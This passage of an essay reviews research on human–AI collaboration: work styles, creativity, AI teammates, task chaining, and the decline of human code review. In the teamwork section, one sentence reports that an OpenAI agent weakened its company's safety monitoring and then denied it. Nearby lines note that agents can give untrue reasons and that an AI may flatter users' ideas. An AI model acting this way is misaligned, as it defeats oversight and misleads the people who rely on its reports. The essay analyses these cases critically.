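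*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate an industry's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then did the calculation in Excel. A cyborg would have given GPT-4 the data, asked for the growth rates, questioned one that looked odd, and had it redo the analysis. Among the self-automators, 44% submitted GPT-4's text unchanged. Nobody let the AI decide what to do while keeping control of how to do it.

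Centaurs and cyborgs both use AI to augment their work, but self-automators automate the task without their employer having chosen this, and the employer may not notice. Candelon and colleagues point out that a cyborg who accepts a draft after long revision and a self-automator who accepts the first one can look identical in records of how often staff accept the AI's output.

Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that cyborgs were about as persuasive as centaurs, and self-automators were less persuasive. Some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its own work, then believed its confident defence of a wrong answer. The same model had produced both the answer and the check from the same data, so they had no independent second opinion.

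These results are weak evidence that the centaur style is more accurate in general. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would fail, which favoured the people who relied on it least. The styles might have ranked differently on the shoe tasks, where GPT-4 raised everyone's scores. There were also only about 34 centaurs, and because the consultants chose their own styles, the centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with. A fairer test would assign the styles at random and include both tasks that the AI gets right and tasks that it gets wrong.

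Candelon and colleagues recommend the centaur style for decisions where mistakes have serious consequences, partly because they think it builds expertise. Judged on accuracy alone, this was good advice for using GPT-4 on the brand case. But if an AI analyses such cases better than the consultant, requiring her to do the analysis herself could make her recommendation worse.

### Better stories, less variety

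In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories online and gave some of them story ideas from a language model. The 600 people who evaluated the 293 stories found those written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another.

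Each writer therefore does better by using the AI, while readers as a group get less variety. The researchers warn in the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* that this loss of variety could grow, because writers whose AI-inspired stories get better ratings have a reason to use AI more.

Similar drafts are fine for an insurer's letters, but variety matters when someone collects many ideas and keeps the best, as a publisher or a product designer does. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. Suppose AI raises average quality by 0.3 standard deviations but shrinks the spread by a fifth. The best of ten is then 0.3 + 0.8 × 1.54 = 1.53 standard deviations above the old average, about the same as without AI. The best of a hundred falls from 2.51 to 2.31.

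These numbers are invented. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar the stories were, not how much their quality varied, and two stories with the same plot can differ greatly in quality. But the calculation shows why a firm that keeps one idea in a hundred should worry more about variety than a firm that uses every idea.

### How the order of work shapes ideas

The arrangement of work between people and AI may also affect what kind of solution they find. Raisch and Fomina (2025), in *Combining Human and Artificial Intelligence*, compare three ways of searching for solutions to new problems with people searching unaided:

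- In autonomous search, the AI explores on its own, and the solutions are more distant from what the organisation already knows.
- In sequential search, people and AI work one after the other, and more of the solutions are local, meaning close to existing practice.
- In interactive search, people and AI go back and forth, and more of the solutions recombine existing elements.

Suppose the insurer wants fewer burst pipes. An AI searching alone might borrow a method that gas companies use to listen for leaks. If the staff list their usual measures and the AI refines them, they may produce a better inspection schedule. A back-and-forth discussion between the staff and the AI might combine the insurer's network of plumbers with its discount scheme, giving customers a lower premium once a plumber has checked their pipes. On this view, the insurer should choose the arrangement based on how far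 from its current practice it wants to look. The argument is theoretical and still needs experiments that compare the three arrangements on the same problem.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested the related question of where to put one person in a process that AI otherwise runs. Each story passed through six stages: planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision. Whoever handled a stage saw the prompt and the output of the previous stage. Some chains were all people, some were all AI, and in others people did only the planning, the writing, the reviewing or the revising. The experiment had 333 participants and 427 stories, and separate non-expert judges rated how creative the stories were.

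The all-AI stories were more creative than the all-human ones but less varied. When people did the planning, the stories were just as creative as the all-AI ones and more varied. When people did the revising, variety also rose, but creativity fell. Variety rose much less when people did the writing or reviewing.

This is probably because people more often cut or rebuilt parts of a story, while the AI tended to keep what was there and add detail. An unusual human plan therefore survived the later AI stages. A human reviser could also make a story less like the others, but the judges would probably have liked the text better before those changes.

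Each arrangement had only about 24 complete chains, so the comparisons are not very precise, and professional writers might revise better than these participants. Human planning didn't make the stories more creative than those the AI produced alone, so the partnership's only advantage was variety.

People can sometimes also raise quality by setting the direction. *Scanvas* (2026) is a system that uses AI to develop ideas and look for promising combinations of them. The researchers found that a larger share of the ideas got high ratings on several measures when people steered the search than when the system ran by itself. They suggest that people could see promise in half-formed ideas and turn the search towards them. The automated version could examine far more combinations without tiring anyone, so a firm might let it search widely and have people redirect it from time to time.

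### Does human editing still add quality?

In law, AI's early gains were mostly in speed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz in which 59 law students drafted documents. GPT-4 saved them a lot of time but changed the quality of their work little or not at all. In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students AI help reading legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

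The 2026 paper adds a randomised trial on debt-collection lawsuits in which the creditor seeks a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant has not responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant that highlighted and cited passages were faster and more accurate. Their task was checking rather than drafting. Highlights and citations direct readers to the original document, where they can quickly verify the AI's claims, while readers given a summary may skip the document.

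AI made little difference to the quality of research proposals. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 one-page computer science proposals from student teams, some consisting only of people and some including AI. Human reviewers scored the two kinds of proposal about equally, and both improved substantially when the teams revised them a week later. The AI may have been an adequate replacement for a human partner, as it was in a product-development experiment at Procter & Gamble. But both kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so differences in how hard the questions were could have hidden a real difference in quality.

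People may also edit too lightly when a draft reads well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The more readable they found an abstract, the less they changed it, whoever had written it. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that editing mostly caused small shifts in properties such as economy, structure and coherence. Light editing is sensible if the draft is good, but the BCG memos show that a text can read well and still recommend the wrong brand.

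Human editing is therefore most likely to improve a draft when the editor knows something the AI doesn't, as the assessor does about the parquet. Without such knowledge, a person who rewrites a good draft may well make it worse, as the revisers in the story experiment did. How often professionals improve the drafts of current models remains uncertain. Noy and Zhang, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all measured what people produced with AI, but none had graders score the AI's unaided work for comparison.

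Having an AI grade drafts before and after editing could bias the result, although it would be the cheapest way to fill this gap. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to the proposals written with AI, but human reviewers did not. Human graders tend to favor persuasive prose, so someone who knows the facts of the case should mark accuracy separately from style.

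## AI as a member of a team

An editor who knows something the AI doesn't can improve its draft, and several colleagues together usually know more than a single editor. But a group has to find out who knows what and use that knowledge before it decides. When the insurer's assessor, fraud investigator and surveyor discuss a doubtful claim with an AI, the AI may contribute useful facts, but they also have to keep it informed and check what it says.

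### What a teammate has to do

Seeber and colleagues expect a machine teammate to find information that tests assumptions, argue with evidence about whether a claim holds, and propose solutions to problems that nobody has neatly defined. In 2018 they put this idea to researchers who study collaboration, and 65 of them sent back 819 suggestions for research. A group of 12 sorted these into three areas of design:

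- **The machine:** how it looks and speaks, what it can sense, how it learns and explains itself, and how people notice when it goes wrong.
- **The collaboration:** how large the team should be, who does what, and how the machine's contributions fit into the team's routines.
- **The institution:** who is liable for the machine's decisions, and what rules and training people need.

They also identified 17 "dualities", effects that could turn out well or badly. A machine that takes over searching and calculating could add to what a team knows, or it could let the members' own knowledge fade. People might come to trust it, or lose trust when it contradicts them. It might improve the team's decisions while making people less able to criticise them. It could also speed up the work until people can no longer keep up. These were informed guesses made before ChatGPT existed, but several match what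 later experiments found.

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) had earlier listed much the same requirements as Stowers and colleagues: team members must be predictable, be open to direction, and share the knowledge they need to understand one another, or "common ground". Klein and colleagues also require a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, clear up misunderstandings, and warn the others before dropping out.

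If the insurer's AI stops receiving the surveyor's reports, the compact requires it to tell the group rather than keep advising as if it had read them. Being open to direction means the investigator can tell the AI to leave one builder's quotes alone while the police look into them.

Common ground takes effort even among people. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues watched, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure. Machines often leave out this kind of check. An aircraft's automation can compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The pilots then take over late and unprepared. An alarm set to a fixed threshold is of limited help because it usually goes off too early or too late.

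Some of the requirements conflict. A machine that adapts to its colleagues becomes harder for them to predict, and messages that keep the group informed take time to write and read. Klein and colleagues therefore added that all members must help limit the time and effort that coordination takes.

"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" (2004) says that no machine could fully enter into the compact between human teammates, and describes future agents as teammates in the way a young child or a novice can be. Language models have removed one obstacle, since they can explain a plan and take correction in ordinary words, but the compact still requires good faith. The OpenAI agent could communicate well, but it broke the compact when it weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied having done so.

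### The case against the word "teammate"

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues that designers should stop portraying AI as an autonomous teammate and describe it as a powerful tool. He argues that a system can be highly automated and still leave people firmly in control. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) summarises the approach as one in which a person previews what the machine will do, starts it, and manages it while it runs.

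Shneiderman objects that the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do better, such as searching huge databases. Shneiderman also objects that the word blurs responsibility, and said in a keynote that "only humans are liable, legally and morally".

Sarkar (2023) argues in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* that calling AI use a collaboration gives the machine credit for the labour of the people behind it, including workers in the Global South. He points out that nobody says a carpenter collaborates with a hammer.

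Defenders of the word "teammate" reply that its critics wrongly assume a teammate of humans must itself be human. McCarthy gives the example, taken from several researchers, of search-and-rescue dogs, which work in real teams with their handlers. The dogs don't think like people, and they are useful because they can do things that people can't. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, similarly argue that good teamwork depends on both complementary contributions and mutual understanding.

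Comparing AI to a dog addresses the worry about imitating people, but it doesn't help much with the worry about responsibility. Everyone knows who a dog's handler is, while it may be much less clear who is responsible for an AI in an office. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) reports interviews with designers and developers, one of whom said that once an AI feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". The interviewees were happier to treat AI as a teammate when exploring early ideas, as long as a person clearly had the final say.

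*Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) recommends logging an AI agent's actions, having the agent give a reason for each change, and requiring a person's approval at set points. These measures would help a developer who is formally responsible for a change that an agent made across many files. The logs are probably more valuable than the stated reasons, since an agent can give a plausible reason that isn't the true one.

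A third group of researchers avoids both words and studies how well people and machines perform together in what they call "joint activity". McCarthy gives an example from chemistry, where the task was to identify compounds with certain properties. Chemists were right about 66% of the time and the machine about 72%, but the machine reached about 76% when the chemists' intuition guided which data it gathered, which is synergy because the combination did better than either alone. This approach seems the most sensible for judging performance, although the employer must still decide who answers for mistakes.

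### Pairs, individuals and GPT-4 at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (*Organization Science*, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on AI in teams. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI based on GPT-4. Each pair worked by video call and had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as is usual for early product work at the company.

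Experts who didn't know who had used AI then rated the proposals. The table gives quality in standard deviations above the average for people working alone without AI.

| | Quality | Proposals in the top tenth | Rise in positive emotions (SD, relative to working alone without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 6% | 0 |
| Pair, no AI | 0.24 | 10% | 0.27 |
| Alone, with AI | 0.37 | 8% | 0.46 |
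| Pair, with AI | 0.39 | 15% | 0.64 |

Individuals with AI did at least as well on average as pairs without it, so the AI provided some of what a colleague usually provides. Its effect on pairs is less clear. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.39, so the AI may have done nothing for pairs or helped them as much as it helped individuals.

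Because the AI added 0.37 for individuals and only 0.15 for pairs, the researchers suggest that roughly 60% of its benefit to individuals came from replacing a colleague's contribution. They call the figure indicative, but even that may be too strong, because the difference between 0.37 and 0.15 could be due to chance.

The experiment also cannot show synergy, because it did not test the AI working alone. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. Some of them had surely questioned and redirected the AI first, but others may have added little to what GPT-4 would have written by itself.

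This AI was also barely a teammate by the standard of Seeber and colleagues, since people used it by typing prompts. The experiment shows that a responsive tool can bring some of the benefits of a colleague. It doesn't test an AI that contributes without being prompted, like the one in the insurer's group.

#### Expertise and emotion

Without AI, researchers working alone leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards marketing ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared, and the more balanced proposals were no worse. Pairs working without AI tended to produce proposals that were either clearly technical or clearly commercial, perhaps because one member dominated. More of their proposals fell in between when they used AI.

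People who rarely worked on new products also gained from AI. Those working alone with AI scored 0.32 higher than similar people working alone without it, while pairs without AI in which neither person regularly did such work scored barely higher than those working alone without it. An inexperienced colleague may have little to add on an unfamiliar task, whereas GPT-4's training covered most subjects that either person might have missed.

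Participants reported how they felt before and after the task. Those with AI became more enthusiastic and less anxious or frustrated than those working alone without it. But all the participants had signed up to learn about generative AI, so those who got to use it had an obvious reason to enjoy the day. These feelings may not last, and a pleasant discussion isn't always productive. The researchers point out that some disagreement can lead to better ideas.

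#### Generating ideas and choosing among them

Each individual or pair came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it. AI raised the average quality of the five ideas, while the gap between the best and the worst stayed about the same, but it didn't help people choose among them. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Choosing at random would have picked the best idea 20% of the time.

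People who used AI still ended up with better ideas, because they had better ones to choose from. The researchers suspect that the AI flattered people's early ideas, or that people understood an idea less well when they hadn't thought of it themselves. They can't tell which, and participants may not have asked the AI to help them choose. A firm could try having people generate ideas with AI and then choose among them without it, which the experiment didn't test.

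Pairs with AI produced the most proposals in the top tenth, but their lead over individuals with AI was uncertain (p = 0.06), and their lead over pairs without AI was more so (p = 0.19). The researchers also took up this question after the experiment had begun, so the result needs another test. If it holds, adding a second person would be worthwhile for a firm that wants only the very best idea.

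All of this evidence comes from strangers who worked together online for one day with an AI that is now far out of date. A current model would probably raise the quality of individual work further. It is hard to predict whether it would make a second person more or less useful, because that depends on what knowledge the person can add to the model's output.

### When the AI is a partner or a player

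Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested an AI that was closer to a teammate. They randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The partners shared an online workspace, where the agent could send messages and edit the work.

People paired with an AI sent fewer social messages and produced more per person than people paired with each other. Measuring output per person favors the AI pairs, though, because each had only one person. The AI pairs wrote better text but made worse images. When the researchers ran the advertisements online, those from the two kinds of pair performed about equally well overall. Because the experiment had nobody working alone, it compares AI partners with human ones but doesn't show how much either adds.

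A clumsy partner does more harm when team members must act at the same moment than when they work on something like an advertisement, where one member can redo what the other has done. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a 2025 laboratory study by Dell'Acqua and others in which teams did worse with an AI player, although the AI was better at the task than people were. Trust fell, and the players failed to coordinate.

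OpenAI Five, a team of five AI players, beat top human players at *Dota 2*, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. Stowers and colleagues describe a later match in which the AI players had human partners and did worse. The AI players had learned the game by playing with other machines, so they expected their teammates to play like machines.

Good human teams rely heavily on what Stowers and colleagues call implicit coordination, in which members act on what they expect a teammate to do next without stopping to ask. To do the same, a machine needs a working model of what its teammates know and want. Without one, it can take excellent actions that its teammates aren't ready for.

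This also explains why trust and coordination tend to fail together. A player who can't predict the AI has to watch it or work around it, and either response makes the player less predictable too. Asking people to trust the AI more wouldn't help them predict what it will do. Practising together might help, as it does among people, if the AI's behaviour stays stable long enough to learn. Frequent model updates make its behaviour harder to learn.

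### The cost of working together at Gap

If coordination is the problem, an employer might try to organise it. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers work at Microsoft, and all participants could use Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

Pairs had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half worked however they liked. The others had to discuss the plan on a video call, then have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

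The organised pairs did much worse than the other group. Only 71 of 97 finished a plan, compared with 93 of 97, and their plans scored an average of 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6.

Several things besides the procedure may have contributed to the five-point gap. The organised pairs worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning. The pairs that failed to finish may have differed from the rest. The AI model that did the grading favoured long documents. The researchers found that none of these could explain the gap by itself. On the most favourable assumption about the missing plans, for instance, the organised pairs would still be 3.3 points behind. But by a rough calculation, all three together, each at the largest size the researchers considered plausible, would reduce the gap to less than one point.

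The shortfall in finished plans is stronger evidence that the need to coordinate hindered the pairs, because it doesn't depend on the grading. Of the 62 organised pairs whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 23 never managed to meet, so they couldn't carry out the procedure. The pairs that followed the instructions scored about the same as those that never met (12.5 and 12.3), although the researchers didn't randomly assign pairs to these two groups.

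According to Farach and colleagues, a procedure is worth following if the knowledge it brings together outweighs the effort it takes. At Gap, the researchers had matched people from similar parts of the business where they could, so partners may have had little to teach each other. Copilot, which wrote the first draft, had only what they said aloud to work from. A procedure might do better with partners who know different things and have more than half an hour.

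The same experiment tested whether it helps to think of AI as a partner. For a second task, which people did alone, the afternoon group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" and to go back and forth with it, while the morning group learned about its features. Average scores didn't differ significantly (18.1 and 17.3 out of 20). More of the afternoon group got full marks (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose that measure after seeing how many scores were at the maximum. The afternoon group's results also come from less than half of its members, because the rest submitted nothing. So there is little evidence yet that thinking of AI as a teammate improves people's work or does harm.

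### Private conversations and shared memory

By default, most people use AI in a private chat, and their colleagues see only the output. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) observed how this affects a group. They gave three teams of four AI researchers 100 minutes to produce a research paper using any of several AI tools.

The tools produced text faster than the teams could check it. Observers logged 33 uses of AI and recorded no decision to accept, change or reject the result in 27 of them. Team members may have made some of those decisions privately, or the observers may have been too busy to write them down. But members of all three teams complained of having too much to read, and two teams said they had "plowed ahead" instead of vetting the results. One team stopped using AI while it designed its experiment, because a mistake there would have spoiled all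 the work that followed.

Private chats also left people unaware of what their colleagues were assuming. In one team, an AI-written summary had so many unexplained acronyms that the other members struggled to understand it. In another, one member merged everyone's contributions using their own judgement. One participant concluded that AI is a "multiplier for personal work, not team work".

This was a small pilot with a very tight deadline and no comparison group, so the deadline may have caused much of the trouble. Four people without AI can also fail to read one another's work. But AI can make the problem worse, because a colleague who spends a day on an analysis has time to mention it to the others, while one who gets it from an AI in two minutes may have three more before anyone hears about the first.

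The participants wanted ways to share their AI sessions and to work through the stages one after another instead of in parallel. Sankaran and Banerjee suggest tools that connect the members' separate chats, point out disagreements between them, and send claims to the group before it acts on them. Nobody has yet compared such a tool with private chats in a controlled experiment.

### Who gets to check what

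A shared record doesn't ensure that the right person reads it. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) studied this in 1,482 simulated sessions. An AI agent had to answer questions about archaeological data, such as which century copper use first peaked in. It worked alone or with one or two simulated people, one instructed to think like a data analyst and the other like a researcher. The language model DeepSeek V3.2 played every part.

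Adding team members lowered the agent's score. It scored 0.71 out of 1 alone, 0.68 or 0.69 with one partner, and 0.63 with both. The larger team exchanged more messages but often didn't act on good advice. On a question about copper, the simulated analyst asked for broader evidence, but the agent answered without it, giving the 9th century BCE instead of the correct 35th century BCE.

The researchers then had the team members write down, before starting, who knew what, who would do what, and what evidence the answer needed. The members also decided which steps required approval and from whom so that, for example, the agent couldn't change the final answer until the analyst agreed.

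| Team of three | Score | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|
| No added structure | 0.63 | 6 |
| Shared record only | 0.69 | 15 |
| Approval only, with approvers fixed in advance | 0.64 | 7 |
| Shared record, and approvers chosen by the team | 0.76 | 18 |

The shared record and the approvals worked best together, perhaps because the record showed whose approval the team needed and the approval step made the agent wait for it. In the insurer's group, this would mean agreeing at the start that the surveyor must approve any figure for structural damage and the investigator any accusation of fraud. Otherwise the AI might ask whoever happens to be online.

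The structured team scored 0.76 and the agent working alone scored 0.71, but the standard errors are 0.05 or 0.06, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The lone agent's answers were also slightly better supported by the evidence in its sessions. The results therefore suggest that structure can offset the harm done by adding members, but they do not show whether a team is worth using instead of a single agent.

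Simulated people are a poor guide to that last question, because they all had the same model's knowledge and differed only in what they were told to attend to. A real surveyor has inspected the flooded kitchen and may know things that no one else in the group could work out. But the best simulated team sent three times as many messages as the team without structure, and a busy surveyor might not read them all.

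## Handing whole pieces of work to AI agents and checking them

In the simulated archaeology sessions, the agent did the analysis while the other team members advised it and approved its answers. People take on a similar role when they give an AI agent a long piece of work. The insurer's assessor might tell an agent to read the policy, price the damage and write to the homeowner, instead of just asking software for a repair estimate. She would then specify what she wants and check only the finished letter. The time she saves depends on how often she has to check, and the quality of the letters depends on which errors she can find.

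### Why neighbouring steps share one check

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A firm can arrange each step in one of three ways. A person can do it by hand. A person can do it with AI help, which here means asking the AI to carry out the step and then reviewing the output. Or the AI can do the step and pass its output straight to another AI step without anyone reviewing it.

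A chain is a series of consecutive steps done by AI. The person reviews only the final output, so the last step is augmented and the earlier ones are automated. In the researchers' example, a data scientist defines a business question and asks an AI for a report. The AI finds the data, runs the analysis and writes the report. The data scientist then reviews the report and presents the findings, so the five-step job now involves three human tasks.

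Suppose one round of requesting and reviewing the final output takes t minutes, and the AI completes each step i with probability qᵢ. If the chain fails, the person starts it again, so the expected time is

T = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Adding a step to the chain leaves t unchanged and only makes failure more likely. If the AI is reliable at that step, the increase is small.

Here is an example for the assessor, with invented times and success rates:

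| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, including her review | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the policy | 5 min | 6 min | 95% |
| Price the damage | 20 min | 9 min | 90% |
| Write the letter | 15 min | 6 min | 95% |

| Arrangement | Expected time |
|---|---|
| She does everything by hand | 40.0 min |
| She reads the policy; AI prices and writes, and she reviews each step | 21.3 min |
| She reads the policy; AI prices and writes, and she reviews only the letter | 12.0 min |
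| AI does all three steps, and she reviews only the letter | 7.4 min |

The assessor is better than the AI at reading policies. Even a perfect AI would not be worth using for that step alone, because requesting and reviewing its summary takes six minutes and reading the policy takes her five. But once the AI is pricing the damage and writing the letter, having it read the policy too adds only 0.4 minutes of repeated attempts and saves her five. A firm can therefore automate a step that a person does better. Economists usually expect each step to go to whoever has the comparative advantage in it, but handing the AI a chain of steps can overturn that rule.

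In the example, the policy should join the chain once the AI reads it correctly more than about 58% of the time. An improvement from 30% to 50% would change nothing in the assessor's day, while one from 50% to 70% would remove a step. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect better AI to have little effect for a while and then to abruptly change how work is organised.

The order of the steps also matters. If the assessor had to phone the homeowner between pricing the damage and writing the letter, the chain would split in two and each part would need its own review. The researchers contrast lecturing, where background research and making slides form one block of preparation, with tutoring, where similar work alternates with questions from a student. They expect AI to save more time in lecturing.

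Data on American occupations fit the model. The steps people hand to AI tend to come one after another, and occupations whose AI-suitable steps are scattered use AI for fewer of them. However, a GPT model put each occupation's steps in order, and it may have placed similar ones side by side, which would produce some clustering by itself. More convincing evidence comes from comparing occupations that share much the same step. AI is more likely to do that step in the occupation where it also does the neighbouring ones.

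### What the final check can miss

The model assumes that reviewing the end of a chain takes no longer than reviewing the last step alone, and that the review catches every failure. Both assumptions are doubtful for a claim letter, where a reviewer might miss an error such as a parquet floor priced as laminate.

In the invented example, each review takes 21 minutes if the assessor has to recheck the policy and the price to be sure of the letter. The full chain then takes 26 minutes on average, longer than reviewing the AI's work step by step, because she finds an early mistake only after the AI has built on it. If she reads only the letter and misses three in ten bad ones, about one letter in 15 goes out wrong. If she instead reviews the AI's work after each step and misses mistakes at the same rate, about one in 21 does, assuming she reads the policy herself without error.

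Long chains therefore suit work in which a mistake anywhere shows up in the final result. In other work, they save a firm time by leaving mistakes in steps that nobody checks. Software development offers the best evidence of what happens in practice, because programmers reviewed one another's work long before they had AI, and their tools record those reviews.

### More code than reviewers can read

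A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can inspect before merging them. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

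Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused. The researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI, after comparing developers with themselves before and after they adopted it and with colleagues in the same months. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at the same time, so it could be due to better models and AI reviewers or to something unrelated.

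The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by using AI to review the work. The share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in a review fell from 39% to 21%. By these figures, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. In the chain model's terms, the company had extended many of its chains past the point where a person used to check.

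The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, because the number of reversals grew more slowly than the number of changes. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it may mean that many of the old human reviews had caught little. But developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem, and code that is hard to understand or maintain may cause trouble years later. He and colleagues say they can't rule out such problems. They also studied a company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In its older code, the gain from adopting AI was small and not statistically significant.

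Human review is declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the code changes without detectable AI use, and the share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with it. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for the others. The fall for the other changes suggests that reviewers with too much to read skim everything, including code their colleagues wrote by hand.

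*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted changes in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the reverse was true for work without AI. These contributors may have been submitting simpler changes, but they are also the least likely to spot an AI's misunderstanding of the project.

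He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also want companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. The company they studied officially measured success by merged pull requests, which count the same whether or not anyone has read them, so this measure would have shown little about its reviews.

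### From written code to software people use

A company can also keep its checks and let finished work wait for them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looked for such bottlenecks among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools privately.

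Programmers save their work in small units called commits. Tools that complete code as one types raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. The gains shrank as the work came closer to something a customer could install:

| Output per developer | With all three kinds of AI tool, relative to none |
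|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers explain this by human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage in which both count equally (an invented simplification), this gives

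output = [½ × (AI's work)⁻³ + ½ × (human effort)⁻³]^(−1/3)

If human effort stays at 1, raising the AI's work from 1 to 2.8 raises output by 24%, and even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. Once the AI's work reaches 2.8, hiring another reviewer or shortening each review would raise output far more than a faster coding agent would.

The 30% is based on the number of releases, not how much is in each one, so it may understate the improvement. But while the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four large marketplaces the researchers examined, total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. Either many of the new apps are poor or customers take time to find the good ones, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves.

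More capable agents could relieve the bottleneck by producing work that needs less review, or by taking over later stages. The company studied by He and colleagues did the latter when it moved reviews to AI. Whether that is wise depends on what its human reviewers contributed.

### Reviewing an agent that knows more than the reviewer

Reviewers can no longer assume they are better at the work than the agent. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. One of these problems could take a world expert a day, and specialists in neighbouring fields much longer.

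At first the researchers thought Astra had got several more problems wrong. The experts who had supplied those problems then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. After they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. An expert with the power to overrule the agent would have replaced its correct answers with her own wrong ones. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that experts who regraded leading physics tests found faults in the tests.

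Yet the disagreements were useful, because they showed where someone had made a mistake. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 1,000 calculations wrong and a reviewer who redoes them all gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent and they never reach the same wrong answer, they will disagree on 118 calculations. The agent will be right in 98 of these, the reviewer in 18, and neither in two. If she always overrules the agent, accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. If she instead looks more closely at each disagreement, she has only 118 calculations to recheck, and they include all 20 of the agent's errors.

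But redoing everything takes a day per problem to check work that cost $3. A weaker reviewer is more useful when she can check an answer without producing one. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the problems, failed one because it took its starting data from a published paper instead of using the data specified in the problem. A reviewer could have caught this error by comparing the agent's inputs with the request, although Chandra and colleagues call the model's errors subtle. Two weaker models reused formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime in a four-dimensional problem, a mistake that an expert would see at once.

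The reviewer may also have to correct the request. After the tests, the researchers found that two of their problems left a convention unspecified, so more than one answer was acceptable. An agent can't be blamed for choosing one they hadn't intended. Similarly, the assessor may know whether the insurer wants a quick settlement or a precedent for future claims, but the agent couldn't infer that from the file, however good it is at pricing floors.

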